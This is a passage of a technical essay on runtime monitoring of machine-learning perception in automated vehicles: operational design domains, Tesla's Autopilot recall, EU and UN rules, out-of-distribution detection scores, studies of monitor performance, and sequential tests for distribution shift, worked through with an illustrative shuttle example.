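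A camera's ability to see is also hard to monitor if the monitor relies on the same camera. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating crashes in reduced visibility that involved Tesla's FSD driver assistance system. In the crashes it had reviewed by March 2026, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash (NHTSA, 2026). In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is now examining an updated version of FSD's degradation detector. A roadside visibility sensor would give the shuttle a check that does not fail along with the camera.

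### Limits that nobody enforces

A limit reduces risk only by the share of forbidden trips that it actually prevents. Let m be the miss rate for snow, meaning the share of snowy trips that go ahead anyway. The illustrative failure probability per completed trip in city B is then

P(failure) = (1.88 × 10⁻⁶ + m × 20 × 10⁻⁶) / (0.98 + 0.02m)

| Miss rate for snow | Failure probability per completed trip |
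| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.92 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 3.95 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50% | 1.20 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100% | 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ |

If a ban on snowy trips is written only in the manual, it may fail to prevent up to 100% of them. To meet a target of 10⁻⁵ failures per trip, the operator would have to prevent at least 60% of snowy trips. The 60% figure assumes that the snowy trips that still take place are as dangerous as snowy trips in general. They may be safer if the monitor mostly misses light snow, or more dangerous if it mostly misses sudden snowfall during a trip.

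Tesla's Autopilot shows how hard it can be to enforce operating limits when a person shares control. Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering, and the driver has to supervise it constantly. NHTSA began investigating it in 2021 and reviewed 956 crashes. According to The Washington Times (2024), the agency found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected from Autopilot and what it could do, which led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

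On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall for all its models equipped with any version of Autopilot. NHTSA quotes Tesla's statement that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update, which Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened* describes as including extra checks when drivers used Autosteer outside controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged. The software could evidently distinguish these roads, but the update added driver checks there instead of making Autosteer unavailable.

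In April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a follow-up inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the recall was adequate. The agency knew of at least 20 crashes involving updated vehicles, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). When NHTSA tested vehicles with the camera obscured, it could not identify a difference in when driver warnings began before and after the update. ABC17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* adds that owners had to opt in to the update and drivers could easily reverse it.

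The follow-up inquiry appears to be still open as of October 2026. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 vehicles, or 98.8%, as remedied by 28 January 2026. This figure measures how many cars have the software but does not show whether the software prevents misuse. The 20 crashes do not show this either, because nobody can tell whether the crash rate fell without knowing the distance driven before and after the update.

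The recall was mainly about keeping drivers attentive and only partly about where they used the system. But both problems arise because the manufacturer relies on the driver to respect a limit that the car could help enforce. The shuttle has no driver to misuse it, but its dispatcher could still override a hold when passengers are waiting.

### Whether the written domain is the real one

Even a perfectly enforced ODD may not match the conditions in which a learned model works. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that people describe a domain in terms of roads and weather, while a neural network processes arrays of numbers. The conditions that people find difficult, such as fog, may not be the ones that make the model fail. They give the example of an object detector that labelled street art on a building as a bus, and also cite Uber's fatal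 crash in Tempe.

Hodge and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with a traffic sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned to recognise the sign because the training data contained too few examples. The model may also fail to learn another European sign because of the training settings its developers chose. An ODD monitor could at best detect that the car had left Europe. It would not warn about either European sign, so the engineers would need a different kind of monitor for those, such as one that compares inputs with the training data.

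Ryan and McDermid fear that more detailed ODDs and more testing against them will create false confidence. They propose examining the trained model to find its actual domain:

1. Use the human description of the domain to design the model.
2. Probe the trained model for gaps, building on existing methods for testing robustness and detecting unfamiliar data.
3. Translate the gaps into a refined description that safety engineers can analyse.
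4. Look for a way to manage each gap elsewhere in the system, and retrain the model only if the risk is severe and there is no more effective remedy.

The third step may be the hardest, because a region in the model's internal representation may not correspond to anything a person can name. Monitoring is also difficult, because engineers would have to decide whether brief or frequent departures from the actual domain are tolerable, and sensors might not show when one occurs. Retraining could also change the domain, and the safety measures would then need revision. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible the approach is and report no experiment.

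The weighted sum shows when such gaps would matter for the shuttle. Suppose all its dangerous failures in dry weather involve buses covered in advertising. In city A, it meets such a bus on one dry trip in 10,000 and fails on 1% of those trips. This gives the illustrative failure probability of 10⁻⁶ in dry weather, so the estimate for city A is correct even if nobody knows about the gap. If such buses are ten times as common in city B, the failure probability in dry weather rises to 10⁻⁵. Even with snow excluded, the overall figure would then be about 10⁻⁵ per trip instead of 1.92 × 10⁻⁶, and the weather limits would not reveal the difference.

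A domain that people can read is still worth keeping. A dispatcher can apply "no snow" with a weather forecast, and a regulator can write it into an approval. The rule can also stay the same when developers retrain the model. Developers can also use it to decide where to look for gaps, which is why Ryan and McDermid's own method starts from a human description. Their objection is strongest against a safety case that treats compliance with the ODD as proof that the model can handle everything inside it. The shuttle's operator could keep the written ODD as an outer limit and add known gaps, such as buses covered in advertising, as further restrictions.

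### What EU and UN rules require

In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 is in force for the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a route with fixed end points, as the shuttle does, as well as automated parking. The manufacturer sets the boundaries of the ODD, and the European Commission then imposes these duties:

- The system must recognise its ODD conditions, including rain and snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings, road category and, where applicable, geographical area.
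- It must detect when a condition no longer holds and be able to anticipate an exit from the ODD.
- At the boundary, it must bring the vehicle to a safe standstill and warn the on-board or remote operator, if there is one.
- It must record each such manoeuvre, with the time and position and, as appropriate, the reason.
- The operating manual must state the environmental conditions necessary for safety. The regulation itself gives "no snow" as an example.

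The manufacturer submits the manual with its application, and the authority attaches it to the approval certificate, so the shuttle's ban on operating in snow would be part of the approved documents. The list of conditions that the system must recognise does not include road grip, although the regulation mentions road surface condition when it defines control strategies.

EU rules limited new registrations under this scheme to 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. The amendment on valet parking, in force since 24 March 2026, lifted that limit for parking systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). The amendment also requires the operating manual to include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD.

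Systems that leave the driver responsible come under different rules. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver control assistance systems, has been in force since 22 September 2024. The European Commission applies the regulation's technical requirements to vehicles with these systems on a voluntary basis.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted new rules for automated driving more generally. UN News (2026) reported that they should enter into force in about a month, but that timeline does not apply to UN Regulation No. 185, the part that provides for vehicle approvals. In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object to the regulation. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot be in force before the end of January 2027.

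The UN forum adopted a companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, for countries with other certification systems. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft required manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, road characteristics, weather and lighting, and other road users. It also required them to monitor vehicles in service and use what they learned to refine their account of the hazards.

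GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that both UN texts rely more on the safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, and that they leave a common taxonomy for describing the ODD to later work. Until one exists, one manufacturer could exclude "snow" while another excludes visibility below 500 m in snowfall, and an authority would have to work out whether the two limits rule out the same trips.

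## Detecting a single unfamiliar input

The shuttle's written limits exclude snow but do not mention buses covered in advertising, so a monitor that checks only those limits would not raise an alarm for such a bus. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor can detect conditions that nobody listed. It compares each input with the model's training data and raises an alarm if the input is too different. Because it checks one input at a time, other tests that examine many inputs together are needed to detect that snow has become more common over a season.

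### From image to alarm

When the shuttle's camera takes a picture, the monitor works in four steps:

1. The driving model, a neural network, processes the image. Its inner layers reduce the image to a list of numbers called features. Its last layer produces one number, called a logit, for each class, such as "car" or "pedestrian".
2. The monitor calculates a score from the features, the logits or the image itself.
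3. It compares the score with a threshold that engineers set in advance.
4. If the score is on the wrong side of the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and the shuttle starts a fallback, such as slowing down.

Much of the research builds on four scores. In the formulas below, x is the input, z_k is the logit of class k, and h is the list of features.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability in 2016. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the score is the largest of them:

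MSP(x) = max_k [exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)]

A low value means that no class stands out, which suggests an unfamiliar input. But networks often give a high probability to a wrong answer, partly because the formula uses only the differences between logits. Suppose the shuttle's model gives an ordinary van logits of 10, 2 and 1 for car, cyclist and pedestrian, and gives an overturned trailer 5, −3 and −4. The differences are the same, so the model assigns "car" a probability of 99.95% in both cases.

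The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, also takes account of the overall size of the logits:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The van has an energy of −10 and the trailer −5. Inputs with high energy count as unfamiliar, so a threshold of −7 would separate the two. This works only if unfamiliar objects produce smaller logits, which is not guaranteed.

Lee and colleagues (2018) used the features instead. They measured the Mahalanobis distance from the input to the nearest class average:

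M(x) = min_k [(h − μ_k)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_k)]

Here μ_k is the average feature list of class k in the training data, and the covariance matrix S describes how features vary around those averages. The formula gives the squared distance, measured in standard deviations. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, unrelated one has a standard deviation of 0.1, a difference of 0.5 is half a standard deviation in the first but five in the second. The method assumes that each class forms a single bell-shaped cloud.

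Nearest-neighbour distance, which Sun and colleagues applied to this problem in 2022, drops that assumption:

D(x) = ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖

After scaling every feature list to length 1, the monitor finds the k-th closest training example, h₍ₖ₎, and measures the distance to it. If three stray pictures of snow ended up in the shuttle's training data, snow would look familiar with k = 1 but probably not with k = 5. The monitor has to store the training features and search them for every new image.

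An autoencoder can score how unfamiliar an image is without using the driving model. It is a separate network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Developers train it on familiar images, so it should rebuild those well and others badly. The score is the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. If the autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar images equally well, the score won't distinguish them from familiar ones.

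### How well the scores work

Researchers usually report two figures for a detector. The first, AUROC, is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The second is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector misses when engineers set its threshold to give false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs.

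*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports average results for an older network, ResNet50, trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The unfamiliar images came from three collections unlike ImageNet. Energy had an AUROC of 89% and missed 38% of the unfamiliar images, softmax had 85% and missed 51%, and Mahalanobis distance had 74% and missed 63%. On pictures of textures, however, Mahalanobis distance missed fewer than the other two scores. An operator cannot know in advance which kind of unfamiliar input will arrive, so an average over benchmarks is a weak reason for choosing a score.

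Unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data are much harder to detect. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project had rechecked 50,000 ImageNet photographs and left 2,597 without a class. Annotators for the new test confirmed that 655 of these show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. The researchers tried 21 detection scores on eight networks, including recent ones. The best pairing of score and network still missed 64.4% of the images at a 5% false alarm rate, and the best score on ResNet50 missed 80.2%. The study also covered models that match images with text, and no method missed fewer than 51%.

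The difficulty likely has two causes. First, the familiar and unfamiliar images here come from the same collection. Most benchmarks take their unfamiliar images from another collection, so a monitor can pick up differences in how people gathered the photographs. Second, the unfamiliar objects resemble the training classes, and learning to tell those classes apart doesn't require a network to learn features that separate a new object from the class it most resembles. The electric scooter that a detector mistakes for a pedestrian on the shuttle's route is a similar case.

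Another reason to be suspicious of good results on close inputs is a mistake described in *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), in which evaluators relabel a class from the training data as unfamiliar. The monitor's description of familiar data already includes that class, so the score may reflect this contamination instead of the monitor's quality.

The same weakness appears in data other than photographs. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector trained without labelled examples of unfamiliar inputs had a median AUROC within one percentage point of chance.

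### What the theory rules out

Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that in several settings no method can learn OOD detection, but note that the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, work out which assumptions determine whether it can be learned.

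In their definition, an algorithm has access only to familiar examples. It must get as close as required to the lowest possible error rate, with high probability, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a stated family. If the two distributions overlap, no detector can be perfect, because some inputs could come from either. The table shows their results for distributions that do not overlap.

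| Further assumption | Learnable? | With a number of examples fixed in advance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Not in general | No |
| A gap of more than a fixed size separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs | Yes | If the familiar region has a limited size |
| The probability density of one of the two varies smoothly | Yes | If the familiar region has a limited size |
| The familiar region has no dents or holes | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
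| The familiar region has no dents or holes, and its distribution has a density | Yes | No |

Any finite set of training images is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so a monitor needs a further assumption. It is enough to assume that every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance τ from every familiar one. The monitor can then safely accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest, which is nearest-neighbour detection with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. As training examples accumulate, the accepted region grows to cover nearly all familiar inputs.

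Covering the familiar region completely can take a great many training examples. If the region is a cube ten times as wide as the gap, in a space with only eight features, it takes at least 25 million. Most networks use far more than eight features.

These theorems concern the worst case in a family of distributions, so a monitor could still work well on one shuttle route. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. The theorems do rule out a guarantee based on familiar data alone. The gap is an assumption about inputs that nobody has collected, so a safety case has to support it in some other way. The Denison barb suggests that the gap can be very small.

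### Setting a threshold without examples of the unknown

Engineers usually set the monitor's threshold by running it on familiar images held out of training and choosing the value that rejects 5% of them. With 1,000 such images, the true false alarm rate would probably lie between 3.6% and 6.4%. This method does not measure the miss rate, which depends on unfamiliar images that the engineers do not have.

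Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested whether other data could help. They took 24 monitors for image classifiers and nine threats, which included new classes, blur, changed brightness and deliberate attacks. For each threat, they set the threshold with four different collections of images:

- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat itself
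- familiar images and examples of the other eight threats
- all of these together

They counted an alarm as correct if the classifier had mislabelled the image. The classifiers mislabelled between 7% and 27% of the familiar images, so some familiar images also warranted an alarm.

Thresholds were best when the engineers had examples of the threat itself. Adding the other eight threats made the results worse, and then it no longer mattered whether the relevant threat was in the collection. Without examples of the threat, the best choice was to use only familiar images and to maximise the g-mean:

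g-mean = √[(1 − miss rate) × (1 − false alarm rate)]

Thresholds set using the F1 score, a more common measure, rejected every test image in 116 of 864 trials. This stopped when Dang and colleagues balanced the data.

The shuttle's operator could therefore set a good threshold for snow by collecting pictures of snow. The monitor would probably perform worse on a hazard nobody had thought of than it did in tests. Dang and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier studies, many of which tuned and tested their monitors on the same kind of threat.

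### How often an alarm is right

The g-mean gives equal weight to the two error rates, but snowy trips are much rarer than others. Suppose an illustrative monitor treats snow as unfamiliar, raises an alarm on 90% of snowy trips and gives a false alarm on 5% of the rest. The share of alarms that are right is

P(snow | alarm) = 0.90 × P(snow) / [0.90 × P(snow) + 0.05 × (1 − P(snow))]

| Per 100,000 trips | City A | City B |
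| --- | --- | --- |
| Snowy trips | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 1,800 |
| Missed snowy trips | 10 | 200 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 4,900 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 1.8% | 27% |

The monitor has the same error rates in both cities, yet an alarm is 15 times more likely to be right in city B. For half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09% in city A, but only to 1.8% in city B.

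An alarm that is usually wrong can still reduce risk. If the operator cancelled every trip with an alarm before the shuttle entered the snow, the illustrative failure probability per completed trip would fall from 2.89 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.00 × 10⁻⁶ in city A, and from 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.06 × 10⁻⁶ in city B. City A would lose 5.1% of its trips for a reduction of less than 10⁻⁶ per trip, while city B would lose 6.7% for a reduction about 20 times as large. These figures assume that staff respond to every alarm, and they may stop doing so if alarms are wrong 98% of the time.

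The 5% in this example is a share of trips, whereas benchmarks report false alarms per image. At ten images a second, a 20-minute trip produces 12,000 images, so a 5% false alarm rate per image would mean 600 false alarms per trip. To limit false alarms to 5% of trips, the rate per image would have to be about four in a million if errors were independent. Errors are not independent, because successive images are similar, so the real requirement would be less strict. Even so, a benchmark result is weak evidence of how often the shuttle would stop.

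### Unfamiliar and wrong are different properties

An operator wants a warning when the model is about to make a mistake, and an unfamiliar input is only an indirect sign of that. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly. They argue that developers should judge monitors by how well they detect inputs outside this scope.

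A model can be right about unfamiliar inputs. One of their image classifiers was 93.7% accurate on ordinary test images, 80.4% when they doubled the brightness, and 37.9% when they quadrupled it. There is no obvious point in this series at which the images become "out-of-distribution". A strict monitor would reject the images with doubled brightness, although the classifier labels four out of five of them correctly.

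A model can also be wrong about familiar inputs. To measure this, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, which used the known origin of each image to reject all unfamiliar images and accept all familiar ones. They tested it with two types of network and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When those images showed new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. It missed even more when the images were corrupted or contained deliberate attacks.

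The 7% is probably too low for real use, because benchmarks contain a large share of unfamiliar images. If only 1% of inputs show a new class, and the classifier gets all of these and about 7% of the rest wrong, the perfect OOD detector would catch only 13% of all errors.

The argument also affects how developers build a monitor. If their description of "normal" includes training images that the model gets wrong, the monitor will accept similar mistakes later. When Guérin and colleagues removed such images from one monitor's data, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of alarms that were right barely changed.

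Even so, familiarity matters in a safety case, because if the shuttle handles an unfamiliar object correctly, that may be luck, and the operator has no record suggesting it will do so again. The kind of unfamiliarity matters too. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that a monitor may detect errors well under one threat and badly under another, so developers should test it against every threat their safety analysis identifies.

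### Predicting missed people

A pedestrian detector's most dangerous error is to miss a person, which leaves no detection to check. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict such misses. They ran the object detector YOLOv8 on about 64,000 photographs containing people and labelled a photograph unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it.

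Their monitor combines the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model. Two small networks convert the two sets of features into two vectors of 64 numbers. The networks are trained so that the vectors point in similar directions for safe photographs and different directions for unsafe ones. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

On 2,693 new photographs from the same collection, the detector found 64.3% of the people. In the photographs that the trained monitor accepted, with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5%. With nearest-neighbour distance as the monitor, it found 65.1%, hardly better than with no monitor. The AUROC for separating safe from unsafe photographs was 93% for the trained monitor and 54% for nearest-neighbour distance. This is the clearest evidence for Guérin and colleagues' argument, because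 the detector missed many people even though the photographs were familiar.

The trained monitor had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from labelled failures. But a simpler monitor trained on the same labels, using only DINO's features, reached 69.1%, so the labels alone do not explain the improvement.

Most of the advantage disappears with unfamiliar images. On six new types, including sketches, cartoons and bad weather, the share of people found rose only from 29.1% to 34.2% on average. In bad weather alone, it rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Zimmermann and colleagues claim 85% for new types of image as well in their conclusion, which their own results contradict. On sketches and handmade objects, nearest-neighbour distance did better than the trained monitor. The researchers also note that running a second large model on every image takes time, which is a problem when a vehicle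 has to brake in time.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

Since each kind of monitor has its own blind spots, engineers may want to combine them. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, propose a framework with three kinds, according to what each one examines:

- An ODD monitor checks the operating conditions against the stated limits, often with separate sensors.
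- An OOD monitor compares the input with the training data, without using the model.
- A model-scope monitor examines the model's features or outputs for signs of an error.

In Hodge and colleagues' traffic sign example, the Chinese sign requires an ODD monitor, the rare European sign requires an OOD monitor, and the sign that the model failed to learn requires a model-scope monitor.

This framework classes all four scores described earlier as model-scope monitors because they use features or logits. Dario and colleagues reason that an unusual feature may come from an unusual image or from the model misreading an ordinary one. But calling nearest-neighbour distance a model-scope monitor does not make it better at predicting errors, as the results on missed people show. Guérin and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the two terms as ways of testing a monitor.

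Dario and colleagues tested the framework on a model that locates the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. They used the synthetic images in LARD, a collection of landing pictures that also includes real footage. They discarded the training images outside the ODD, which left 7,868 of 12,212. They trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 of these, covering 22 runways, and used the other 1,458, covering five different runways, for validation. The test set had 2,212 images, each showing one of 79 new runways, and included some outside the ODD.

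They built a simple monitor of each kind:

- The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against a permitted approach. For example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll by no more than 10°.
- The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges. It rejected the image if any value was extreme compared with the training images.
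- The model-scope monitor grouped the logits from correct training detections and drew a box around each group. It rejected detections whose logits fell outside the boxes.

An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place. The predicted outline matched the true one if their overlap was at least 70% of their combined area. Dario and colleagues report three quantities, each as a share of all images: safety gain (errors the monitors rejected), residual hazard (errors they accepted) and availability cost (correct results they rejected). The last column below follows from the others and gives the error rate among accepted images.

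| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD and model-scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
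| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

(The starting error rate should be slightly higher. The detector found 78.1% of the runways, so with one runway per image, at least 21.9% of the images must contain an error.)

Together, the three monitors rejected almost half of the errors. Dario and colleagues say that this nearly matches the sum of the separate gains and conclude that the monitors are complementary. The separate gains add up to 12.7%, so about a quarter of that total was lost to overlap.

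Most of the gain came from rejecting so many images. The three monitors rejected 41% of all images and removed 9.7 percentage points of error, but rejecting 41% at random would have removed 8.2. Among the accepted images, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two did not reduce that rate, although it rejected another 13% of the images. Only the model-scope monitor was much better than chance by itself, since 38% of the images it rejected contained errors. This calculation understates the value of the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the aircraft within the conditions that the safety case covers, even if the detector would have worked outside them.

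In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three levels. The position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the corruption. The table shows some of the results, again as shares of all images.

| Corruption | Detector wrong | Errors rejected by OOD monitor | Correct results rejected by OOD monitor | Errors rejected by model-scope monitor | Correct results rejected by model-scope monitor |
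| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |

The OOD monitor let through no errors in noisy images, but only because it rejected practically all of those images. In light noise, the rejected images included the 68% that the detector had handled correctly. The monitor rejected about 19% of images with light or medium frosted blur, the same as for ordinary images, but 72% of those with heavy blur. In medium blur, it rejected 16% of the errors and 22% of the correct results, which is worse than rejecting images at random.

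In heavy noise, the detector was wrong on four images out of five, and the model-scope monitor rejected only 6% of those errors. Dario and colleagues explain that noise disturbs the model's internal values, which the monitor also depends on. They therefore recommend running the OOD monitor first, so that the model-scope monitor only has to judge images that look normal. They accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images because such images should be rare, but they consider the loss of correct results on ordinary images too high for safety-critical use.

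## Detecting a change in the conditions as a whole

An OOD monitor whose training data include snow will accept pictures of snow, however many arrive. If city A's weather became like city B's, the illustrative shuttle would become 7.6 times as likely to fail, but each image would still look familiar. Only the number of snowy trips would reveal the change. A single unfamiliar image is little evidence that the conditions as a whole have changed. City A's profile predicts one snowy trip in every 1,000, so one such trip is no evidence that the weather has changed. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) argue in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* that it takes several samples to tell a shift from a rare event.

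### Comparing a recent window with old data

A two-sample test measures the difference between two sets of data and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. For a single number, such as the brightness of an image, engineers often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It works with the cumulative distribution F(z), which is the share of values at or below z, and finds the largest gap between the old and new versions:

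Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose the shuttle's operator takes one brightness value from each of the last n trips and compares them with a much larger record. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test raises an alarm when Z exceeds about 1.36/√n. The profiles of cities A and B are only 0.02 apart in total variation distance, so the true gap between their distributions of brightness, or of any other single measurement, is at most 0.02. The alarm level falls to 0.02 only when n reaches about 4,600.

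Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) extends the comparison to lists of numbers, such as image features. It scores the similarity of two inputs x and y as exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. The statistic is then

MMD² = average similarity within the old data + average similarity within the new data − 2 × average similarity between old and new

The result is close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution. To decide whether a value is unusually large, the analyst pools the data, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large.

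Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such tests on the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10. They changed the test sets by adding noise to images, rotating and shifting them, altering them to fool a classifier, or removing some of the images in a class. They varied the strength of the change and the share of images affected, and gave each test between 10 and 10,000 images. They first reduced each image to a short list of numbers, because the tests work poorly on raw images. The table shows how often some of the tests detected a shift, averaged over all the changes.

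| Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on the model's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier trained to separate old from new images | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The second test did best overall. It runs a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each class probability and tightens the threshold to allow for the number of tests. A developer who already has a classifier needs no further model to detect shifts this way.

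Removing images of one class is a pure case of a shift without odd inputs, since every remaining image is ordinary. The best test detected it only 7% of the time with 200 images and 70% of the time with 10,000. Changes that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to detect, and were found 25% of the time with 100 images. The shuttle's extra snow affects a smaller share still, about a fiftieth of its trips.

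### Testing again every day

These tests keep their stated false alarm rate only if the analyst runs them once, on a window chosen in advance, but a shuttle operator would want to test every day. With independent daily tests at a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm within 20 days is 64%. At a 1% rate, the chance within a year is 97%. The operator could divide the permitted rate by the planned number of tests, but this makes each test less sensitive and requires the operator to decide in advance when testing will end.

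A martingale avoids the problem. It is a running quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 unit and never borrows has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 units, however long the game lasts. Doob's inequality is the general result that a non-negative martingale starting at 1 has a probability of at most 1/C of ever reaching C.

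To use this for monitoring, engineers construct a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value while conditions stay the same, and which tends to grow when conditions change. Engineers can check it after every trip without raising the probability of a false alarm.

### How long the shuttle runs before an alarm

Suppose the operator wants to know if snow has risen from 0.1% of trips to 2%. After each trip, the operator updates a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the record is under the two shares. A snowy trip multiplies the ratio by 0.02/0.001, or 20. Any other trip multiplies it by 0.98/0.999, or about 0.981. If snow still has a share of 0.1%, the expected multiplier is

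0.001 × 20 + 0.999 × 0.981 = 1

The ratio is therefore a martingale under the old conditions. If an alarm triggers when the ratio reaches 1,000, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 0.1%.

If the share has risen to 2%, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

0.02 × ln 20 + 0.98 × ln 0.981 = 0.041 per trip

Since ln 1,000 is 6.91, the alarm takes about 6.91/0.041, or 170, trips to sound. The real average is nearer 200, because the ratio jumps by a factor of 20 at each snowy trip and usually overshoots the threshold. During 200 trips, the illustrative shuttle has a 0.4% chance of a dangerous failure, compared with 0.06% in the old conditions.

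This is much faster than the 4,600 trips that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs, because the operator has specified the change in advance. The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The size of the change.** The ratio tends to fall unless snow makes up more than about 0.6% of trips. A rise to 0.5% would more than double the shuttle's risk but would probably never raise an alarm.
- **Correct labels.** The calculation assumes that the operator knows which trips were snowy. If the operator relied on the illustrative snow monitor instead, the share of trips with an alarm would rise only from 5.1% to 6.7%. Detecting that takes about 2,800 trips.
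- **The starting point.** The ratio starts at 1, as it would on the first day in city B. After 1,000 trips in the old weather, including one in snow, it would have fallen to about 10⁻⁷, and a later change would take about 400 extra trips to detect.
- **Independent trips.** Three snowy trips in a row take the ratio from 1 to 8,000, so a single snowy day could set off the alarm in either city.

A standard solution to the starting-point problem, known as CUSUM, resets the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The 0.1% bound no longer applies, because each reset adds another opportunity for the ratio to reach the threshold by chance. Instead, CUSUM guarantees an average of at least 1,000 trips between false alarms. If trips are independent, the average in this example would exceed 100,000.

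Clustering is more serious. If snow lasts all day, the operator has to count days instead of trips, and the same calculation gives an average wait of about 200 days before the alarm. At 50 trips a day, the shuttle would make roughly 10,000 trips in that time, with about a one in five chance of a dangerous failure. More shuttles in the same city would not shorten the wait, because they would all meet the same weather.

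### Predicting which image is newer

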